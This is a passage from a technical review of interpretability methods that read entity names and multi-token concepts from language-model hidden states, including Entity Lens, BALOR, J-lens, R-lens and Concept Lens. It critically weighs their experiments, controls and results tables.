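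A low score is harder to interpret. If " York" has a probability of 0.85 after " New" without the state, its score can't exceed 0.15, even if the state identifies New York perfectly. The score is most useful for names whose beginnings don't make the end predictable. Without the state, " Chicago" has a low probability after "University of", so a large increase would be informative.

### Entity Lens

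Patchscopes and SelfIE produce descriptions, which are hard to mark as right or wrong. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) sets a stricter task, in which the model must reproduce the exact name the hidden state came from. The paper calls this readout the Entity Lens.

The method takes the state z at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and feeds it to the model in place of an ordinary token's vector. A second vector θ, the task vector, is fed in with z and works as an instruction to write the name. θ is the same size as a hidden state and has no readable content. Training keeps the model frozen and fits one θ per layer to make the correct names as probable as possible across the whole training set. A single vector can't store thousands of names, so the names have to come from z or from the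 model. When a random vector replaced the trained θ, the model produced no correct names.

The names come from CoNLL-2003, a collection of texts with labelled names. The test set has 11,120 examples, of which 87 per cent have two or more tokens in the Pythia tokenizer. The median is three tokens, and some names have 8 to 12. Morand and colleagues tested Pythia and Phi models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one setting, the model receives only z and θ. In the other, it also receives the text from which z came, so it can copy the name.

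The table gives the share of exact matches for Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model.

| What the model had to reproduce | Input | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Embedding of its last token | 33% |
| Name | Average embedding of all its tokens | 51% |
| Name | Last-token state, layer 20 | 64% |
| Name | Last-token state, layer 20, and the text | 93% |
| Random three-token sequence | Last-token state, best layer | 9% |
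| Random three-token sequence | Last-token state, best layer, and the text | 19% |

The model reproduced nearly two-thirds of the names from one state, but the first row shows that it can fill in many of them itself. The model looks up the embedding before any layer has run, so the embedding contains nothing about the earlier tokens, yet the model still got a third of the names right from it. If about 13 per cent of the names are single tokens for Phi-2 as well, then longer names that the model worked out from their last token account for at least 20 of those 33 percentage points.

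The rise from 33 to 64 per cent is therefore the better measure of what the layers add. It is substantial, and it can't come from the order of the tokens alone or from a simple mixture of their embeddings, since the average embedding gives only 51 per cent. (That average loses the order, and the model once turned "ITALY" into "YALIT".)

Morand and colleagues use the random sequences to argue that models handle names in a special way. The difference between 64 and 9 per cent is large, but the sequences are also much harder to guess than names, and all of them have three tokens, whereas some names are shorter. A model that had stored nothing special about names would still complete "Hague" more easily than three tokens cut from the middle of a sentence. Common phrases that aren't names, matched for length and frequency, would be a fairer control.

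The low result with the text present is more telling because guessing matters less when the model can copy the words. The model copied the random sequence in at most 19 per cent of cases, against 93 per cent for names. This supports the idea that names, unlike arbitrary runs of three tokens, form natural units for the model.

How often a name occurs in the Pile mattered more than how many tokens it has. From a middle-layer state, the model could reproduce many frequent names in full but often failed on rare ones. Morand and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't generally store a whole name in the state at the name's last token. This qualifies the common practice of treating that state as a complete representation of the entity. However, the state may hold more about a familiar name, and the model can also finish such a name more easily, so either or both could explain the effect of frequency.

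In some failures, the output was wrong but related to the original name. Phi-2 turned "Roberto Mancini" into "Carlo Mazzone", another Italian football figure, and "Kim Pan Keun" into "Lee Dong-kook". "Guenther Huber" became "Peter Huber". The states seem to have held a nationality or a surname but not the full name, and the model filled in the rest with a plausible one. Each of these fluent outputs would have looked like a successful reading to a researcher who did not know the source text.

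Exact match also rejects correct identifications. "Rangoon" became "Yangon", another name for the same city, and "Major" became "John Major". A state that yields a different form of the name may still identify the right entity. This is one reason Entity Lens can succeed at the last token of a name, even though token erasure has made the earlier tokens hard for a linear probe to find at that position.

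Morand and colleagues also checked whether a single vector could hold a long name. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the model generated a chosen name. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length, so the vector's capacity is not the limit. For the same reason, success would prove nothing if researchers could adjust the vector or the prompt for each name separately. Morand and colleagues avoid this problem by using a single task vector for all names.

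### From reproducing a name to recalling an answer

A study of recall needs answers that appear nowhere in the prompt, but in the main test the text already contains the name. The closest experiment uses Hernandez and colleagues' pairs of landmarks and countries. Morand and colleagues trained a linear map on 50 examples to predict the hidden state of a country's name from the hidden state of a landmark, such as the Eiffel Tower. They then had the model generate the country's name from the mapped state, and the output was exactly right in 74 per cent of test cases. This test checks the complete name instead of only the first token, as the LRE audit recommends, but the trained map may itself supply some of the connection between landmark and country.

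They also applied the lens to "The City of Lights iconic landmark". Over " Lights", the reading becomes "Paris" in the late layers. At the last layer, it is "Eiffel Tower's iconic" over " iconic" and "Eiffel Tower" over " landmark". Neither "Paris" nor "Eiffel Tower" occurs in the text, and the logit lens at that layer shows only "is" over " Lights" and "E" over " iconic". Readings like these would be useful for studying multi-token answers. But this example is only one sentence, and the task vectors were trained to reproduce names at their own last token, not to find answers the model is about to write.

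The version with the text present can mislead. For the sentence "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells", the lens gives "Mandelbrot" at " latter", which Morand and colleagues take as a sign that the model has connected the two. However, the lens already does so at the embedding stage, before any layer has processed the sentence. At that stage it also gives "Mandelbrot" for the comma and " the". The name comes from the text next to the hidden state, and the reading would be the same if " latter" had no connection with Mandelbrot.

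Entity Lens generates only one name for each hidden state, so the right name may rank second for ten layers and never appear. A logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so it can show the right token climbing from rank 310 to rank 9 before it reaches first place. Morand and colleagues suggest beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at every step and would return a list of names. But the model's own probabilities would determine the order of that list, so common names would still have an advantage. Methods that compare each candidate phrase with the hidden state, including those built on trained models such as Oracle Lens, are meant to avoid this.

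### Purple broccoli

Researchers can test when a model's learned associations override a hidden state by using a state that contradicts those associations. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state at "broccoli" in "Here is a purple broccoli" and inserted it into the prompt "The color of x is green or purple?" A model that read the state faithfully should answer "purple", but the model often answered "green".

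They compared objects for which a model clearly preferred one colour with objects for which it had no clear preference. In each case the source text gave the object its second most common colour. The share of answers with that colour was 12 to 28 per cent lower when the model had a clear preference, depending on the model, and 19 per cent lower on average. The two groups contain different objects, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but word counts support the same conclusion. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the odds of a preference were multiplied by about nine for each standard deviation increase in the difference between how often the two colours occur with the object.

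Gong and colleagues correct for this with a second prompt that shows the habit alone. It replaces the inserted state with the ordinary word: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" Their method, BALOR, subtracts the logits of this run from those of the run with the state:

corrected logit = (1 + α) · logit with the state − α · logit with the ordinary word

Suppose "green" has a logit of 5 with the state and 6 with the ordinary word, while "purple" has 4 and 2. The uncorrected answer is "green". With α = 1, "green" gets 2 × 5 − 6 = 4 and "purple" gets 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, so the corrected answer is "purple". For longer answers, BALOR repeats the subtraction at every token. This works more reliably if both runs continue with the same corrected token. Otherwise the runs diverge, and the difference between them no longer reflects only the state.

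The following results are percentages for objects with a strong colour preference. In the open format, the prompt contains a few completed examples and no options.

| Model | Two options, uncorrected | Two options, BALOR | Open, uncorrected | Open, BALOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.1 | 49.4 | 5.4 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.1 | 71.7 | 14.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.4 | 56.4 | 11.0 | 47.6 |
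| Qwen3-4B | 48.2 | 73.5 | 18.4 | 68.9 |

The correction helped every model, with the largest gains in the open format. But with two options, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Llama-2-7B reaches 50% only after the correction, and Llama-3-8B is barely above it.

Another weakness of the test is that the less usual colour is always correct, so a method that always chose it would score 100 per cent without using the state. Subtracting the logits of the ordinary word pushes the answer towards that colour, so some of the gains may come from this bias. One could check this by running BALOR on the state from "Here is a green broccoli". If the answer changes to "green", it depends on the state, but if it stays "purple", the correction has replaced one bias with another.

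The same comparison would also determine whether the model answers "green" because it overrides a state that contains purple or because the state never contained much about purple. Gong and colleagues chose layers where a logit lens suggests that the state favours the right colour, which makes the first explanation more plausible. They didn't apply the method to multi-token names, where the model's learned tendencies may be stronger because each token already written helps predict the next.

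The writing model's knowledge can affect a test even without a strong preference for one answer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines methods in which one language model describes another's internal states. It obtained strong results on a common test of these methods without using the states, because the test questions alone gave the describing model enough to answer. When the two models' knowledge differed, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge.

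### Predicting later tokens and representing the answer

A hidden state can predict later tokens without representing the complete answer. If the state over " in" settles on " New" and contains nothing else, a trained map can still predict " York", because " York" often follows " New". The state goes beyond the first token only if it changes the prediction when that token is already known:

P(" York" | " New", state) compared with P(" York" | " New")

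SelfIE's score is the difference between these two probabilities. A positive score does not prove that the hidden state encodes the full answer, because a state that indicates only an American place would raise " York" above " Delhi" without identifying New York City.

The learned prompt in Future Lens beats pair counts by a wide margin, which suggests that the model's hidden states contain more than the next token. The extra information may be the topic, grammar or style of the text, any of which helps to predict what follows. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026), which draws several future tokens from a model to speed up generation, refers to two hypotheses about why such information exists. An accurate prediction of " York" is compatible with both pre-caching, in which the model computes something now because later positions will need it,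 and breadcrumbs, in which whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later ones too.

*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) also reports that ordinary models hold a large amount of information about future tokens. But its method adds small trained components to the model, so its results partly reflect that training.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a better case for planning because it depends on the sound of the next word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied the linear map from Future Lens to the hidden state from which a model predicts the article. In late layers, the map could predict the word after the article. Computing that word early would help the model choose the article, whereas the model can leave " York" until after it has produced "New". But the map alone can't show that the model used the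 word to choose the article. To test that, a researcher would have to change the predicted word in the hidden state and see whether the article changes too.

For recalled names, the most informative comparison would use answers of the same type that begin with the same tokens. The LRE dataset has 29 universities whose names begin with "University". A researcher could take the hidden state at the end of a question about a University of Chicago graduate and the one at the end of a question about a University of Michigan graduate, insert each into the same neutral prompt, and supply "University of" in both runs. If " Chicago" is more probable with the first state and " Michigan" with the second, the difference can't come from the shared tokens, the prompt or the model's general preference for one university. Swapping the states over many such pairs would also cancel differences in how famous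 the universities are.

If the state is inserted at an early layer, the model has most of its layers left and might use the person's identity and the relation, both carried over in the state, to look up the university in the second run. Inserting it at a late layer leaves fewer layers for this lookup. However, the supplied tokens "University of" can then attend to the placeholder's own state in more of the earlier layers, so a failure with late insertion would be hard to interpret.

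## Ranking complete phrases against a hidden state

A model that writes a name from an inserted hidden state relies partly on its own word associations, and it returns only one name. Other methods start with a set of phrases, give each phrase its own vector, and rank the phrases by how well their vectors match the hidden state. The logit lens also produces a ranking, but these methods can rank phrases such as "black hole" as well as single tokens such as " black".

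### Why averaging token directions fails

The J-lens already gives every token a direction. Let u_w be the row of the output matrix for token w, and let Γ be the diagonal matrix of learned constants in the model's final normalisation. The J-lens logit for w at layer l is

⟨d_l(w), h⟩ / r, where d_l(w) = J_lᵀ Γ u_w

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, and r is the size that the normalisation divides by. Since r is the same for every token, the ranking depends only on how far the hidden state h points along each direction d_l(w). To rank "black hole" alongside these tokens, a researcher needs a direction for the whole phrase.

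The average of the directions for " black" and " hole" is a poor choice. It is the same for "hole black", and it adds nothing to the token ranking, because

⟨½ d(black) + ½ d(hole), h⟩ = ½ ⟨d(black), h⟩ + ½ ⟨d(hole), h⟩

In a text about a golfer dressed in black, " black" and " hole" may both score highly, and "black hole" would then score highly too. The reverse error can occur when a state represents a black hole but is about to produce " black". The state may give " hole" a low score, which would lower the score of the phrase.

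### Phrases stored as single tokens

Some vocabularies have single tokens for what would be a phrase in English. Qwen's vocabulary includes 什么意思 ("what does this mean") and 大概率 ("most likely"), so a J-lens can return either one. In Qwen3.6-27B, 什么意思 and three similar tokens ranked highly on ambiguous sentences. Without intervention, the model recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun. When researchers pushed the hidden states away from these tokens' directions, the model replied with nutrition facts. The intervention also made it miss puns and rhymes more often. Pushing the states in a random direction had little or no effect.

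In a vocabulary without dense tokens, the same lens could show only fragments of the question, so a difference between two models' readouts may reflect their tokenizers. Dense tokens are only a partial solution, because a search through a wide range of texts found just a handful of Qwen tokens that revealed something not obvious from the text itself.

### Template Lens and Oracle Lens

Gurnee and colleagues also proposed two ways to extend the J-lens to phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* describes both and compares them with its own method, Concept Lens.

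Template Lens uses a fixed list of phrases. In the version built for the comparison, a language model writes 200 beginnings of sentences that each phrase would naturally complete, without using the phrase itself. The model under study reads each beginning, and the researchers save the hidden state at its last token. The direction for phrase C at layer l is

t_l(C) = (Σ_l + λI)⁻¹ (μ_l(C) − μ_l)

Here μ_l(C) is the average state for that phrase, μ_l is the average for all phrases, and Σ_l is the covariance of the states. Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the influence of directions in which states vary a lot regardless of which phrase comes next. The small constant λ keeps the inversion stable. The resulting vector represents the state of a model that is about to write the phrase.

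The ranking can include only phrases that are on the list. A list of 12,800 phrases, the size Gurnee and colleagues used, covered only 10.8 per cent of the concepts in the Concept Lens test, and tripling it raised coverage to 25.7 per cent. The phrases came from WordNet, a database organised like a dictionary, which presumably lacks many of the people and organisations that make up 27 per cent of the test.

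Oracle Lens replaces the fixed list of phrases with trained models. The first turns a phrase into a vector. A dictionary of these vectors is used to break hidden states down into phrases, and these decompositions are used to train a second model, the oracle, to write phrases directly from a hidden state. This requires far more preparation than a fixed list, and the public version for Qwen3.6-27B covers only one layer.

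### How reliable is the underlying lens?

Concept Lens builds on a token lens, so it has that lens's errors too. J-lens readings in early layers are often noise. R-lens, which appeared in August 2026, is meant to reduce this noise by computing the matrix J_l differently. This matrix is a Jacobian, a product of derivatives from the final layer back to the layer being read, and errors may build up along the way. R-lens simplifies some of these derivatives without changing the model's own computation, for example by treating the size in the normalisation step as a constant.

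Switching lenses can move an onset by many layers. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", R-lens first shows "Japan" over "sushi" at layer 2, and the J-lens first does so at layer 14. This 12-layer gap is more than twice the gap Gupta and colleagues measured between one-token answers and the first tokens of longer answers in Llama3-8B. Onsets from different lenses are therefore not comparable. In the smallest models tested, R-lens had no advantage.

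Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical explanation for the early noise. They prove that if hidden states were normally distributed, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of a least-squares regression from the hidden state to later final-layer states. Real states are not exactly normal, and the layers in between are nonlinear. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error shrank towards the last layer.

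Gurnee and colleagues' objection that the tuned lens learns correlations, as a regression does, still holds despite the theorem. The proof treats the later states as a function of one hidden state alone, but in a real model they also depend on states at other positions. A regression picks up correlations with those other states, while a derivative holds them fixed.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs contributes most of the Jacobian's size. Many of these pairs link a position to itself, especially in late layers. This ties the lens closely to the next token and makes " York" and " City" less likely to stand out before the model has written " New". Building the lens from only the largest 20 per cent of pairs raised their average concept-recall score over six tasks from 18.7 to 22.1. However, the score counts a concept as recalled if any of its tokens is in the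 top 10, so " hole" alone would count for "black hole".

An informal attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 failed. On 60 prompts, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and nearly tied at the other. The J-lens also did worse on the five tokens after that one, where averaging over later positions should have helped.

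The test built its matrices from only 30 text sequences, compared with 1,000 in the original work. This probably isn't the main reason for the failure, because 150 sequences gave nearly the same result, and a replication on Qwen3.6-27B got usable readings from 25. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the two versions tested are very small (124 and 355 million parameters). Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence during fitting improved the J-lens's median rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though it still did worse than the logit lens. The test did not look for unspoken intermediate concepts, so it provides little evidence about that use of the J-lens, but it does show that the J-lens isn't an improvement on every model.

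### How Concept Lens works

One prompt describes a black hole by its gravity, which traps light, and asks for its boundary, the event horizon. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks " black" eighth. Concept Lens searches for the rest of the phrase and then checks the whole phrase against the hidden state.

To collect candidate phrases, the method takes possible first tokens from the top 100 of the lens's ranking, with separate quotas for ranks 1–20, 21–50 and 51–100 so that the highest ranks don't use up the whole search. It then gives the model the original prompt inside a fixed instruction, which states that a model reading this text will think of a concept, and starts the concept with one of these tokens. The model completes the concept in several ways, each with at most four tokens in total. The method keeps at most 25 candidates at each layer.

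Each candidate C then goes into a second fixed text, the carrier. This tells the model to remember the concept, names it, and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." The method reads the hidden states over that last sentence, at a layer c, and combines them:

v_C = Σ α_t · (h_t(C) − μ_t), summed over positions t

The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so differences between the states must come from the candidate. Subtracting μ_t, the average state at that position over 300 calibration words, removes what the sentence contributes. The weights α_t add up to 1 and are larger at positions where the states for ordinary one-token words agree better with those words' J-lens directions.

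The carrier layer is late in the network (layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), but a researcher may want to read an earlier layer s. The method therefore looks for a vector at layer s that would have the same effect on the final layer, according to the J-lens:

v_C,s = the vector v that minimises ‖J_s v − J_c v_C‖² + λ‖v‖²

The second term stops v from becoming very long in directions where J_s has almost no effect. Finally, the candidate and every token w in the vocabulary receive scores on the same scale:

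score(C) = m · ⟨unit(Norm(J_s v_C,s)), Norm(J_s h)⟩

score(w) = m · ⟨unit(u_w), Norm(J_s h)⟩

"Unit" means rescaled to length 1, and m is the median length of the output matrix's rows. Including m puts the scores on a familiar scale without changing their order. In the example, "black hole" scores highest among all phrases and tokens.

A phrase's score does not depend on the probability with which the model proposed it. Unlike in Patchscopes or SelfIE, fluency therefore does not directly raise the score of a wrong phrase, though it still helps the phrase become a candidate.

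The search excludes names longer than four tokens and drops a candidate if a longer candidate begins with it. If "New York" and "New York City" are both candidates, only "New York City" remains, so the method would miss the answer "New York".

The following table lists the computing resources needed for Qwen3.6-27B, excluding those for the J-lens itself. An A100 is a graphics processor used for AI.

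| Method | Layers | Preparation, A100-hours | Other preparation cost | Median time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | None | 4.4 seconds |
| Template Lens | 52 | 20–30 | $1,500–2,000 | 0.56 seconds |
| Oracle Lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) | None | 5.1 seconds |

### Recovering words from their pieces

A phrase like "black hole" has no J-lens direction of its own, so there is nothing to compare its vector with. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* therefore tests its vectors on 500 words that are single tokens in all five of its models. The researchers split each word in two, such as "air" plus "port", built a vector from the pieces with the carrier, and checked which of the 500 words' J-lens directions was closest to it. The closest direction was the original word's in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases. Using the direction of the first piece, or the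 average of both pieces, identified the right word in at most 66.8 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the carrier can combine the pieces of a word, but the choice was fairly easy. "Airport" only had to be closer than 499 other words, most of them presumably unrelated. As in Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the test also covers only words that the model has processed as single tokens, whereas phrases of two or more words make up 63 per cent of the concepts in the main Concept Lens test.

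### Finding a concept the prompt does not name

The main test uses the 2,400 prompts from the first-token experiment, which form 1,200 pairs. Both prompts in a pair ask for the same property of different concepts. The method succeeds if the concept ranks in the top 10 among all tokens and candidates in at least one layer of a band chosen beforehand. The table shows the results as percentages. "Covered" means the concept was among the candidates in at least one layer of the band.

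| Model | J-lens, covered | J-lens, top 10 | R-lens, covered | R-lens, top 10 | Template Lens, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 44.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4 | 37.4 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6 | 31.5 | 65.6 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1 | 23.1 | 43.0 | 40.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4 | 46.5 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 |
| Average | 43.5 | 36.6 | 61.7 | 54.5 | 21.7 |

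Most failures occur because the right concept is missing from the candidates. When the researchers added it at every layer, Concept Lens ranked it in the top 10 for 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. A researcher who already has a list of possible answers could skip the search and avoid most of these failures.

With the right concept supplied, Template Lens reached 67.5 to 80.8 per cent. Its task was harder because its target competed with 38,400 stored phrases, while the Concept Lens target competed with at most 25 others at each layer. Both targets also competed with the whole vocabulary. Part of the difference between the methods' scores may therefore come from the number of competitors rather than from better vectors. Scoring the same short list with both methods would show whether it does.

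Counting a success at any layer also raises the results, because each band contains 26 to 52 layers and every phrase gets many chances. The paper's random baseline, which shuffles the ranking at each layer, gives at most 0.33 per cent even with the right concept supplied, but this is a weak comparison, as it was for first tokens.

Success can be very rare at a single layer. To compare Concept Lens with the public Oracle Lens, the researchers had to use layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the layers where first tokens become easy to read. The right concept appeared among ten outputs for 26 of 2,400 prompts with the J-lens, 67 with the R-lens and 52 with Oracle Lens. These results provide little evidence about which method is better at layers where concepts are readable.

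The wording of the prompt also matters. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the prompts as questions or instructions ending in "Please provide only the answer:". In Qwen3-14B, the J-lens version succeeded on only 0.3 to 4.2 per cent of these, depending on the wording, compared with 31.5 per cent of the full set in its original form. In Gemma-3-12B, it succeeded on 43.0 to 56.3 per cent of the rewritten prompts, above that model's original result. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts.

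A model might go straight from "boundary", "gravity" and "light" to "event horizon" without representing a black hole, in which case the test would count a perfect readout as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that they can't confirm that the intermediate concepts are present, so the success rates don't estimate how often the method reads a state correctly.

### The prompt's contribution

The model sees the original prompt when it proposes candidates, so it could work out "black hole" from the description without using the hidden state. To measure this, the researchers had the models propose concepts without first tokens from the lens. The right concept was among the candidates for 54 per cent of prompts on average, compared with 62 per cent when R-lens supplied first tokens. Qwen3.6-27B did better without the lens (61.7 against 43.0 per cent). Much of the coverage therefore comes from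 the prompt.

The score is supposed to connect the candidate phrases to the hidden state. One test used only cases where the model had proposed the right concept without help, and compared the state-based score with the phrase's average log-probability per token as a continuation of the prompt. With R-lens, the state-based score put the right concept in the top 10 more often in every model, but by only 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points in the three largest. The comparison also favored the state-based score, because it used the best result from 32 to 52 layers, while the log-probability gave only one ranking. In those three models, this test gives little reason to think that the hidden state adds much to what the prompt already suggests.

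A better test keeps the candidates and their vectors fixed and changes only the hidden state. The researchers combined the candidate lists from the two prompts in a pair and scored them with each prompt's state, at one layer chosen beforehand. With the matching state, the right concept reached the top 10 among all tokens and candidates in 60.5 to 87.0 per cent of cases. With the other prompt's state, it did so in 0.7 to 10.1 per cent. The matching state also gave the right concept a higher score than the other prompt's concept in 92.7 to 99.2 per cent of comparisons. Since the candidates were identical, the prompt's influence on the candidate search can't explain the difference.

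The test could include only pairs where both lists contained the right concept, which left 98 to 204 of the 1,200 pairs, presumably the easier ones. The test also shows more about the hidden state's topic than about the exact phrase. When the researchers ranked only the candidates, the right concept came first in 5.1 to 13.3 per cent of cases but was in the top 10 in 61.0 to 88.2 per cent.

For comparison, suppose a state revealed only which of the two prompts it came from. If all 25 candidates from that prompt then ranked above the others, in random order, the right one would come first in 4 per cent of cases and reach the top 10 in 40 per cent. The method clearly beats this baseline for the top 10 but only slightly for first place. Some candidates ranked above the target may be other wordings of it, such as a plural, so the method's rankings may understate how often it identifies the right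 concept.

Concept Lens can also score descriptions that aren't names. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the same remark appeared in a sarcastic conversation and a sincere one, and the phrase "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic one and 4,930th in the sincere one. A single chosen example doesn't show how often the method would detect sarcasm.

### Swapping one concept for another

If a vector really stands for a concept, replacing it should change the model's answer in a predictable way. For each pair of prompts, the researchers removed the first concept's direction from the hidden states and added the second's. Let c and d be the two directions, rescaled to length 1. The edited state is

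h′ = h − ⟨h, c⟩ c + β d

The researchers set the strength β to the size of the second prompt's own state along d, so they did not have to tune it to get the result they wanted. In several layers, they removed c at the last 12 positions of the prompt and added d at the last few positions, one for each token in the second concept.

The second prompt's answer then entered the model's top 10 in 27.6 to 60.9 per cent of trials. In 15.7 to 59.4 per cent of trials, the original answer also dropped out of the top 10. Both changes occurred in 1.4 to 9.8 per cent of trials with Template Lens directions, and in 0.8 to 1.6 per cent when random directions of the same strength were added.

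Adding d without removing c often raised the new answer but left the old one in place. The original answer stayed in the top 10 in only 30 to 43 per cent of trials when c alone was removed, compared with at least 90 per cent when a random direction was added. This suggests that the model was using something along c. The random control only added a vector, so it doesn't show how much damage an ordinary deletion would do. Removing the direction of an unrelated concept would be a closer comparison.

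The swaps don't show whether the model applies the prompt's question to the new concept or just produces a word associated with it. Adding the direction for "black hole" might raise the rank of "event horizon" regardless of the question. One could test this by adding the same direction while using prompts about different properties. If the answer changes to suit each property, association alone can't explain the result.

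### Phrases that share a first token

The benchmark contains 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, which first-token scoring can't separate. The researchers counted a pair as separated only if each prompt's hidden state scored its own concept above the other. Concept Lens separated 22 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, 26 in Gemma-3-12B, 19 in Qwen3-14B, 26 in Qwen3.6-27B and 25 in Llama-3.3-70B. If every comparison were an independent coin toss, about nine pairs would be separated.

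Averaging the directions of all the tokens separated 7 pairs in each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B, but 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, four fewer than Concept Lens. In Llama, the later tokens' own directions seem to contain much of the information that distinguishes the phrases. The researchers read each model at a layer where earlier tests had shown a clear signal for Concept Lens, which favours that method. With only 37 pairs, the differences between models are also uncertain.

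Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that ranking whole phrases can separate answers that get the same first-token score, although recognising a described concept is a different task from recalling where somebody studied.

The 69 universities in the LRE dataset would suit a test of recall. A researcher could build a vector for each name and score all of them against the hidden state at the end of a question about a graduate. The vectors would cover every possible answer in the dataset, except for other wordings of a name. If the graduate went to the University of Chicago, the rank of that name among the 29 that begin with "University" would show at which layer it starts to score above the others, before the model has written any of it. As a control, the researcher could shuffle the correct answers among the graduates.
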